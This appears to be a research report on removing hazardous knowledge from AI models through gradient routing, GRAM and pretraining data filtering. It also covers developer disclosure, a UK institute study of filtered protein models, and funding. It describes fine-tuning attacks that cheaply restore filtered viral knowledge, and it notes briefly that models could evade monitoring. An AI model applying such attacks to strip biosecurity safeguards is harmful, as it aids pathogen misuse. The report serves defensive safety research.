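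Their experiment closest to hazardous knowledge used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They confined what it learned from 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to chosen neurons, then deleted those neurons. The deletion initially harmed the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than those of virology papers. After repair training and brief retraining on two virology documents, the error on virology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. This shows that some of the knowledge had been in the deleted neurons, but retraining on two documents is a very weak attempt to recover it.

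**Selective Gradient Masking.** Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the point at which the blocking happens. The original method interrupted the error signal as it travelled back through the layers, which also distorted the changes to other parameters and still let some unwanted knowledge through. Selective Gradient Masking works out all the changes as usual and then discards those that would alter the general parameters. It divides the training text into three groups:

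- On text that the classifier confidently labels as unwanted, only a small reserved set of parameters learns.
- On text that is confidently harmless, the method switches the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
- On uncertain text, the whole model trains normally and the method relies on absorption.

To measure how much unwanted knowledge escapes into the general parameters, the team trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and then tried to delete the Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it:

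$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage in the new method fell as the models grew from eight million to 64 million parameters. The researchers checked the proposed explanation by looking at the gradients and found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved parameters.

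They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which discarded articles classified as biology, and a strict one, which also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general knowledge, their method removed more biology than either filter. Fine-tuning restored the biology in 350 steps with their method and with the strict filter, 325 with the weak filter and 50 with RMU, so their method resisted tampering about as well as filtering did. It removed at least as much biology as the strict filter while keeping more of the neighbouring sciences, but the model needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general ability.

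**GRAM.** The detachable modules that Roland and colleagues developed are the latest version of the idea. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. The output of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here E_core is the general part of the layer, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if the operator switches that module on and 0 if not. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, while the core learns only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. Letting the core learn more often improves the model's knowledge of virology but makes that knowledge harder to remove.

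In that experiment, the team trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialist code. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. This is the main reason a company might prefer GRAM. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a plain-language account of the research, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities.

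GRAM came close to filtering both in what it removed and in what it kept. The researchers scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match its performance. This score is roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown, and a score of 1 means no loss. With half of the labels hidden, filtered models scored 0.85 on subjects they were meant to lack, where lower is better, and GRAM scored 0.60, which still means that the model had learned a good deal. The labels were hidden at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as virology written in unusual language. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the questions still to study.

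The team trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to five billion parameters, and GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, which agrees with Rathi and Radford's result. In absolute terms, however, the larger models still knew more about the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The team trained each of the two largest sizes only once, and its one unexpected result, a gain in virology when that module was on, came at five billion parameters.

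A simpler alternative to GRAM is to train one filtered model and later use LoRA to add each sensitive subject separately. This did about as well as GRAM in the main experiments. GRAM did better only when an operator switched on several subjects at once or when labels were missing.

GRAM's resistance to tampering is less certain than the comparison with filtering suggests. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens per subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million in their attacks on filtered models. Roland and colleagues say their test represents a limited attacker, and they expect that someone with much more data would recover part of the knowledge. They have not tested whether GRAM still works after a developer trains the model to act as a chatbot. They measured only how well the model predicts text, not whether it answers dangerous questions.

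Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and says it is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that using it in production would take considerable effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

### Who supplied the people and the computers

| Project | People | Money and computing | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing (2024) | Researchers in the MATS programme | MATS, Manifund and the Long Term Future Fund | 0.7 billion parameters |
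| Selective Gradient Masking (2025) | Anthropic fellows and staff, with a researcher at Constellation | Anthropic Fellows Program | 0.25 billion |
| GRAM (2026) | AE Studio, an independent researcher and two Anthropic staff | AE Studio; Anthropic (computing for the tests at different sizes) | 5 billion |

Gradient routing began outside Anthropic, with charitable support. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave feedback and provided money through the funding platform Manifund for experiments on larger models. By December 2025, Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, who had also worked on the original method, were both at Anthropic. *Gradient Routing* had reported that the method was sensitive to its settings and harmed general ability. The project had the continuity that short fellowships often lack, because two of the original researchers could work on a version that did less harm to general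 ability.

AE Studio, a consulting business that spends part of its income on alignment research, did most of the work on GRAM. Its *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* describes the project as joint research, and two Anthropic researchers, Cloud and Cem Anil, were among the authors. AE Studio had also shared early results with Shilov's team, so the two teams were learning from each other before either published. GRAM became a spotlight paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

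The Anthropic Fellows Program supported Selective Gradient Masking. The paper's first author, Igor Shilov of Imperial College London, was a fellow, as was Aryo Pradipta Gema of the University of Edinburgh. Anthropic launched the programme as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would work full time with its researchers for six months from March 2025 without becoming employees. The programme now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part. Anthropic offered fellows starting in May and July 2026 a stipend of $3,850 a week.

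Each fellow also gets about $15,000 a month for computing, or about $60,000 over four months. That is more than the ERA fellowship provides, but only about an eighth of EleutherAI's computing contract for *Deep Ignorance*. Fellows mostly use open models and publicly available services instead of Anthropic's own systems. This helps explain why a project backed by Anthropic trained no model larger than 254 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP.

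Anthropic has considerable influence over what fellows study because its researchers propose the projects, though fellows choose among them and help shape them. According to Anthropic, over 35% of past fellows later joined the company. The program is therefore a good route into the field for beginners, but fellows who hope for a job have little reason to pick a question whose answer might embarrass the company. This is less of a concern for Selective Gradient Masking, because Anthropic had no competing product to protect. A fellow testing Claude's safeguards would face a stronger conflict of interest.

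### What developers disclose about released models

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that some developers reported filtering data for safety, but that none described their methods, how much data they removed, or exactly how filtering changed what the model could do. A week later, Chen and colleagues published their study, which provided some of this information, but only for research models. Developers still disclose little about filtering for released models.

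| Model | Material the developer reports filtering | Filter for CBRN knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | Child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence, CBRN | Yes |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge | Yes, reused from GPT-4o |
| Gemma 3 (Google, 2025) | Content that could lead the model to produce harmful output | Not specified |
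| Gemma 4 (Google, 2026) | Child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, low-quality or unsafe data | Not specified |
| Beam (Reflection AI, 2026) | Duplicates, personal data, sexual content | Left for future work |

OpenAI has disclosed the most about an open-weight model. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, but does not describe the filters or report how much they removed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

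Wallace and colleagues tested whether reducing the biology data for gpt-oss had mattered by comparing the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced in the same way. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology once both models had stopped refusing, but it did not. They concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins". They also saw a possible benefit in that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

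This is weak evidence against filtering, because halving a dataset still leaves the model plenty to learn from, whereas EleutherAI tried to filter out nearly all the relevant documents. The comparison also doesn't test the CBRN filters, since nobody trained a version of gpt-oss without them. Doing so would have been expensive, as training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million Nvidia H100 GPU-hours.

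OpenAI based its case for releasing gpt-oss on a test of how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with expert skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing, to search the web, and to answer biology questions, including those in WMDP. The resulting model performed about as well on SecureBio's tests as o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. This test was far more demanding than the fine-tuning attacks in most studies of unlearning or filtering, but it did not measure how much filtering had helped.

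Google is less specific about what it filters. Its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data but does not specify weapons knowledge. NVIDIA, which hosts Gemma 4, describes that model's data in similarly general terms. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers a closed model, lists pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material as filtered content, but not CBRN material. Safety filtering could include weapons knowledge, so the omission does not prove that Google leaves it in the data.

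Under European Union rules, Google (2026) published a summary of Gemma 4's training data that follows the EU's template. AIAL gave the summary a C in its outside assessment, *Gemma 4*.

Meta appears in this literature mainly in citations. Rathi and Radford cite its Llama 3 paper as one example of basic filtering at leading companies, and Shilov and colleagues count Meta among developers that filter. Neither team describes what Meta removes.

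Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company says it has left filtering for individual harms to future work and relies on safety training instead. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but fine-tuning could undo that training. When Beam was released in November 2026, EleutherAI's filtering method had been public for more than a year and had added less than 1% to the cost of training.

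In *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI blames competition and copyright worries for the silence of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said. She also rejects the idea that training datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them, and wanted *Deep Ignorance* to help disprove it.

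In its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI says that most of its effective safeguards come after pretraining, with filtering as an extra layer, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. That reason doesn't explain OpenAI's silence about the filtering it does. It fits EleutherAI's finding that filtering works better for precise facts than for general tendencies, but that finding also favours filtering for detailed knowledge of pathogens.

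Security and competition could justify some of the secrecy, and EleutherAI withheld its filtered documents for security reasons. But neither is a strong reason to withhold the share of documents removed or the results of a small paired experiment like the one Chen and colleagues ran, though even they did not say how much data their filter removed.

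## Government institutes and the extension to biological models

UK AISI is one of the few organizations outside AI companies with the staff and computing to test how well filtering works. In 2025 it helped show that filtering makes language models harder to tamper with. In October 2026 it published a study of protein models in which less than $80 of computing undid the effect of filtering.

### An institute at the centre of government

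UK AISI belonged to the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department. The Cabinet Office announced that it would take over the institute in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). By September, ministers had assigned the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). Responsibility for AI infrastructure went to the business department, which also funds the Isambard-AI supercomputer, so the institute and the computer it used for its protein study now come under different departments.

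The AI Security Institute has salaried researchers, biology specialists, a public supercomputer and working relations with AI companies, a combination that university groups and small nonprofits rarely have. Its Chem-Bio team studies chemical and biological risks from advanced AI. According to the institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the team shares its findings directly with leading companies, British officials and allied governments. The Cabinet Office confirmed in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) that the institute was evaluating the newest models, following work with developers and the US government. SecureBio, which is not part of any government, has also had access to unreleased OpenAI models for testing.

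The institute has used its staff, its biologists and the supercomputer in removal research, but neither of its two main filtering studies depended on access to companies. Institute staff were most of the *Deep Ignorance* authors and seven of the protein study's 12. Both teams trained research models on public data, using designs others had already published. Neither study shows whether the filters inside a commercial model work. The institute might be able to find that out where a university could not.

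### Models trained on DNA and proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model is trained on millions of these strings, with some letters hidden, to predict the missing letters from the rest. The patterns it learns also help it predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which is useful in medicine but could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

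The hazardous knowledge in a biological model consists of statistical patterns. A protein model can't answer questions about growing a virus, so the WMDP benchmark can't test it. Developers also can't train it to refuse requests, because users don't converse with it. Their main influence over a downloaded model is through what it learned in training.

Safeguards on these models are rare. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other biological models it surveyed. Maiwald and colleagues, who carried out the protein study, describe specialized biological models as typically open-weight. Epoch AI found open weights for only about 23% of the models in its survey, but the survey also included general language models.

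The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, and EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes protein models, both filtered their training data. Arc's Evo 2 is a model of DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The exclusion does not cover viruses that infect bacteria. EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3-open, the downloadable version of its ESM3 model. Maiwald and colleagues describe both exclusions but don't say whose advice the developers took.

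EvolutionaryScale's researchers found that ESM3-open was much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but only slightly worse at predicting them in other proteins. This result showed that the filter had an effect, but not how long the effect would last if someone tampered with the model.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues tested Evo 2 by fine-tuning it on viral genomes that Arc had left out of the training data. The team came from Johns Hopkins, Oxford and Stanford, and two of its members, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, later worked on the UK AISI study. Fine-tuning improved some of the model's dual-use abilities, but the team had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

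Wei and colleagues raised similar doubts. In some cases their genome models quickly regained excluded knowledge, and what a model learned about one species carried over to others in the same genus. A simple classifier could also find some useful signals in the models' internal activity without fine-tuning.

### Removing viruses in layers

Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison between filtered and unfiltered models, using ESM-2, an older and widely used protein model from Meta with well-documented training code. The team consisted of UK AISI staff, two independent researchers, and researchers from SecureBio, Oxford and the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre linked to MIT and Harvard. Maiwald belonged to both Oxford and SecureBio. Crook and Felix Jackson of UK AISI were the senior authors.

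They started from UniRef50, a public database with about 50 million protein sequences, and made four filtered versions. Each filter in the table also removes everything that the filters below it remove.

| Filter | Proteins removed | Number removed | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and close relatives from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
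| Tier 2 | Proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Proteins from viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

Arc's exclusion for Evo 2 resembles tier 2, although Arc applied it to genomes. The team also defined two narrower groups, which they used only for testing. One contained human viruses on international or American lists of controlled pathogens, and the other contained only influenza A.

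Sorting proteins is much easier than sorting web pages because the database records which organism each sequence comes from. The team didn't need a classifier to identify topics, but they did have to add three hantaviruses by hand. These viruses cause human disease, yet the database didn't list humans as hosts.

The team trained models of five sizes, from eight million to three billion parameters. At the four smaller sizes, they trained one model on the full data and one on each filtered version. At three billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered, tier 0 and tier 1 models, for a total of 23 models across all sizes. Each model was trained on about 315 billion tokens. Even with a national supercomputer, the team's budget limited each model to one training run of 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2.

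They then gave the models three tests. The simplest measured how well a model could guess a hidden amino acid. The researchers hid one amino acid at a time, and for a protein with n of them they calculated

$$\text{error} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid \text{rest of the protein})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct amino acid. The unit is the nat, and a lower error is better.

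The second test covered mutations. The researchers scored each one by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the new and the original amino acid at that position:

$$s = \log p(\text{mutant}) - \log p(\text{original})$$

Researchers compared the model's ranking of mutations with rankings from laboratory experiments, 31 on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

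In the third test, the researchers checked whether a model's internal activity revealed which amino acids that are far apart on a protein's chain touch once it has folded.

### Less knowledge of some viruses

Filtering made every model worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins. The error on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. The filters were therefore more selective than most unlearning methods.

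In the mutation test, tier 1 filtering made a clear difference only at the two largest model sizes, lowering the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at three billion. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models' correlation for viral proteins still rose by 0.071, about a third of the unfiltered models' gain of 0.196. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23.

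In the folding test, the largest tier 1 model lost 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and gained 0.6 on other proteins. The effect of filtering grew with model size, as it had in earlier studies of language models.

Stricter filters raised the error on viral proteins more, but not in proportion to the number of proteins they removed. At 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many proteins as tier 3 but raised the error only 1.6 times as much, by 0.161 nats instead of 0.102. In *Deep Ignorance*, the much lighter filter also achieved most of the benefit of the strong one. A developer who keeps viruses that infect bacteria in the training data, for instance, would lose only part of the protection.

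A serious weakness, not visible in the averages, is that most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the largest tier 1 model, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the total loss in guessing amino acids among the families with enough test proteins to measure. They were also the only family with a clear decline on the mutation test. For the family that includes influenza, the average correlation fell by only 0.018 across nine experiments.

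Maiwald and colleagues report that the effect was concentrated in viruses that infect humans. Within that group, it was concentrated in viruses that are on none of the lists of controlled pathogens. This is probably because the unfiltered models had learned retroviruses best, so filtering could remove the most knowledge there. ESM-2 is also worse at viral proteins than other protein models. Filtering a better model might remove more knowledge of influenza, but this experiment can't show that it would.

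### What it cost to undo the filter

To simulate an attack, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that tier 1 had removed. They counted a model as recovered once it did as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computing tier 0 models needed to recover their ability to predict amino acids. It covers only the group that took longest to recover, viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the costs are based on the team's assumptions about prices and hardware.

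| Parameters | Computing needed (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 |

The figures are ranges because the team tested each model only at intervals. For the largest model, they assumed that an Nvidia H100 GPU would run at 34% of its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and cost $4 an hour to rent:

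$$\frac{24 \times 10^{18}}{0.34 \times 989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 71{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 20 \text{ hours} \approx \$79$$

The attack used at most 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the number used in pretraining. Restoring the model's ability to predict mutations cost less, about $16 to $23 for the largest model.

The $80 cost is for the viruses that matter least. The 650-million-parameter models recovered on the controlled pathogens for about $4 to $6. On influenza A, they had caught up by the first check, at a cost of less than $2.

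The cost of restoring a model rose with its size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become an obstacle for much larger models. But between 150 million and three billion parameters, the cost grew more slowly than the square of the size. Even if it grew as fast as the square beyond that range, restoring a model with 30 billion parameters would cost only about $8,000. The larger models also needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford had found the opposite with medical text. Both trends are based on only one run per model, so either could change.

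The attack did little damage. At 650 million parameters, it raised the error on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, a larger increase than filtering had caused. After further training on laboratory results for viral and other proteins, the largest recovered model performed almost exactly like the unfiltered one.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the largest tier 0 model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, a normal task for a biologist. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral experiments, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved when given this training, so the filtered model still lagged behind it. The result shows that harmless use can weaken the safeguard in protein models, whereas in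 *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on Wikipedia left the filter intact.

The cost was close to the $50 estimate for *Deep Ignorance*. Finding the right data was another obstacle in that study, but it is not one for protein models, because the missing sequences are mostly in public databases, already sorted by species. The team therefore left out the cost of finding them.

An attacker would still need to know how to fine-tune a model, but this may be getting easier too. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that language models could raise the risk by helping people remove safeguards from biological models, among other ways. It concludes that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse an open model but doesn't block them.

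The study measured how well models predict viral proteins, but nobody yet has a test that converts such scores into a risk of harm. A filtered model might be safe enough because even the unfiltered one would be little help to an attacker. The filtering might also be easier to defeat than these results suggest, since the team tried only one kind of attack. They did not test models that look up related proteins while running, which could use viral sequences without any fine-tuning.

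### Publishing against its own earlier advice

UK AISI had praised data filtering. In August 2025, the institute's Stephen Casper said in the University of Oxford's announcement of *Deep Ignorance* that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". His claim was stronger than the paper's results, which showed every model's biology score rising under attack. The institute's later post, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, named careful selection of training data as one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open models.

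The institute had good reason to publish a less favourable result. Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model openly, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Such a release is irreversible, so wrongly believing that the filter will last could do permanent damage. The institute advises officials and companies on these decisions, and standing by its earlier advice would do it little good if that advice led them to release something dangerous.

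The result was also less of a reversal than it looks. The 2025 post had warned that no technique offered firm guarantees and that new research might change its ratings. The other technique it ranked highest was an audit with full access to a model, including attempts to fine-tune it for harmful uses. Maiwald and colleagues tested their own filtered models in much the same way.

It probably helped that different people did the work. The ratings in the earlier post came from the institute's Safeguards team, the protein study came out under its Chem-Bio label, and the two papers on filtering share no authors. So the Chem-Bio researchers did not have to report that their own method had failed. The institute also had no product whose sales might suffer.

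Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that revealing how cheaply people can reverse a filter could itself be hazardous. They published their conclusion to encourage stronger safeguards and access controls, but withheld the models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code as a precaution. The paper describes the method in enough detail to repeat, but an outsider would have to pay for the pretraining again. EleutherAI, by contrast, had released its models for anyone to test.

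The controls they have in mind would cover either data or models. The case for controlling data is stronger, because the narrower filters mostly affected the virus families they removed, and the models did not readily generalize from the remaining families to the removed ones. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' findings, since a family is much broader than a genus. A restriction would have to cover a whole family to be effective. It would also come too late for sequences already public, so it could mainly protect new data.

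Controlling access to models has a different weakness, which is that AI agents might be able to rebuild a private model from limited public information about it. On the day the protein study came out, the institute also published ReproBAIT, a test it had built with SecureBio to measure whether agents can do this with biological tools.

The protein study appeared three months after the government announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, so the move did not stop this unwelcome news from being published. Its longer-term effect is not yet known. The Cabinet Office also houses a taskforce whose job includes using AI for economic growth, and a future finding might count against a model or company that ministers want to support.

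### Other governments

Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part in this research through the paper by Barez and colleagues on the limits of unlearning. That paper was a much smaller project than pretraining a set of filtered models.

None of the main filtering studies, from *Deep Ignorance* to the work on protein models, has an author from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Canada's AI Safety Institute or the EU AI Office. These bodies may have done such work privately or published it elsewhere, but developers and researchers now cite evidence from other organizations.

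American and European rules have also influenced the field. Maiwald and colleagues relied partly on American lists of controlled pathogens to decide which viruses were of most concern, and Google published its summary of Gemma 4's training data because of EU rules.

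## Who pays: grants, public money and donated computing

Most of these studies had several kinds of support. For *Deep Ignorance*, a cloud company donated GPUs, a fellowship paid part of one researcher's costs, and the attacks ran on a British public supercomputer. The training runs cost $476,000, and the paper doesn't say who paid for them. Philanthropic grants are the easiest support to trace, because the largest funder publishes the dates, amounts and purposes of its grants. Papers usually mention donated computing only in their acknowledgements, without giving its value.

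### Philanthropic grants

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, investigates possible grants and recommends them to donors, mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Both organizations publish the resulting grants on pages such as Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. The table lists 11 grants to organizations connected with removal research. The entry for one comes from Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, part of a database that copies funders' records.

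| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety | February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes | Good Ventures |
| Center for AI Safety | April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support | Good Ventures |
| Center for AI Safety | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant for about a year of running costs | Good Ventures |
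| SecureBio | November 2024 | $4,000,000 over three years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| SecureBio | February 2025 | $3,430,000 | Early warning of pandemics | Good Ventures |
| SecureBio | March 2025 | $37,000 | Testing groups of experts on its virology exam | Longterm Wiki |
| SecureBio | Not given | $1,420,937 over three years | Research on risks from advanced biotechnology | Open Philanthropy |
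| EleutherAI | Not given | $2,642,273 over four years | Nora Belrose's interpretability research | Open Philanthropy |
| Northeastern University | 2024 | $1,095,017 over two years | David Bau's interpretability research | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | May 2025 | $584,108 over two years | Robust unlearning | Good Ventures |

The grants add up to $25.7 million. Only the Carnegie Mellon grant, about 2% of the total, has unlearning or filtering as its stated purpose. The share spent on that work is probably higher, because recipients can use general support for any purpose.

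The Center for AI Safety received $11.1 million in general support, counting the exit grant. WMDP cost over $200,000, about 2% of that sum, so the center could easily have paid for it from these grants. Li and colleagues don't say where the money came from, and Scale AI could also have paid. The dates suggest that the exit grant contributed at least indirectly, because it covered about a year of the center's running costs from October 2023 and WMDP came out five months into that year.

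Funders give exit grants to help recipients adjust to the end of their support. The grant page gives no reason for ending it. The Center for AI Safety had received over 90% of its 2023 income through Open Philanthropy, so it needed other donors. One was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave it $1 million in its 2024 round, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety*. That money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

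SecureBio's largest grant with a stated purpose supports its search for new pathogens in sequencing data, which is unrelated to language models. The $37,000 grant is the only one whose stated purpose mentions SecureBio's AI tests. It paid for a study of how well experts do on the Virology Capabilities Test when they work together, since the usual human score comes from virologists working alone.

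SecureBio could also spend its general support grant on AI work, but the grant provides about $1.3 million a year, and the AI team alone was already spending at a rate of $1.4 million a year in early 2024. The team therefore needs other income, which helps explain why SecureBio asks AI companies to cover the cost of some assessments.

EleutherAI's grant is more than five times the cost of the *Deep Ignorance* training runs, but it pays for research on how models work internally. O'Brien and colleagues thank Belrose for discussions but don't credit her with a role in the filtering. Bau's laboratory at Northeastern also received its grant for interpretability, yet it developed the unlearning method ELM in the same year. Counting only grants with "unlearning" in the title would miss that kind of support.

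### Grants for unlearning

In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, according to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*. The accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes 21 research areas, including "robust unlearning". Open Philanthropy put a star beside its favourite areas and a dagger beside those for which it set a high bar, but gave unlearning neither mark.

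The guide gives two reasons for removing knowledge from models. A model without knowledge of virology might help fewer people build bioweapons, and one without knowledge of how AI companies monitor their systems might be less able to evade that monitoring.

Applicants had to accept a demanding test, based on Deeb and Roger's, in which an attacker with the model's parameters and some of the removed facts tries to recover the rest by any means. According to the guide, existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information.

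This test suits a stolen model better than a published one. It assumes the attacker doesn't have the facts being tested, so a method could pass and still fail against someone who fine-tunes the model on the right scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues used that kind of fine-tuning attack, which is more realistic for hazardous knowledge already in public journals.

Virginia Smith and Steven Wu lead the Carnegie Mellon project, which was funded through a call for technical safety proposals, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques*. The $584,108 grant is about 1.5% of the call's planned $40 million. In the same month, OPTIMAI Lab (2025), an optimization research group, announced a two-year Open Philanthropy grant for unlearning theory and algorithms but did not give the amount. It names its partners only as "Sijia and Shiyu". The first is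 almost certainly Sijia Liu, whose Michigan State group developed the wide-valley approach to unlearning.

Liu also has money from at least two other funders. Michigan State University's *Research Roundup* (2025) reports $268,000 from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, as part of a four-year project with Stanford and Wayne State. That averages $67,000 a year. The project's stated aim is to make models forget harmful or misleading information, with applications in cybersecurity, healthcare and education.

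The third funder is Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organization of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Its grant concerns models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model might leave a dangerous fact out of its answer but reveal it in the reasoning. Liu leads the project with researchers at the University of Texas and the University of Illinois, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, which doesn't give the size of the grant.

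### Support for individual researchers

Some funders support individual researchers instead of projects, and Li and colleagues acknowledge three such sources for WMDP. Alexander Pan, one of the two first authors, held a Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety, named after the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on long-term risks, supported Dombrowski. MATS supported both Dombrowski and Shashwat Goel.

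The paper doesn't specify whether the $200,000 includes stipends or salaries. If it covers only payments to question writers and reviewers, the benchmark cost considerably more to produce.

The ERA fellowship, which partly supported O'Brien's work on *Deep Ignorance*, pays about $1,340 a week at October 2026 exchange rates. Anthropic pays its fellows nearly three times as much, although ERA also helps with travel and meals. A beginner with both offers has a strong financial reason to choose Anthropic.

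### Public money

The AI Security Institute gives its budget on its website as £66 million (about $89 million) a year. That is more than three times the total of the 11 grants above, but it also funds work on cyberattacks, loss of control and many other subjects. The institute has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion.

It contributes to removal research mainly by paying salaries. *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study both drew most of their authors from its staff. These salaries would not appear in grant records, although a nonprofit that had to hire these people would need a large grant.

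The institute also funds outside researchers and reports over £15 million in grants. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund's subjects include preventing AI misuse, which is broad enough to cover both unlearning and filtering.

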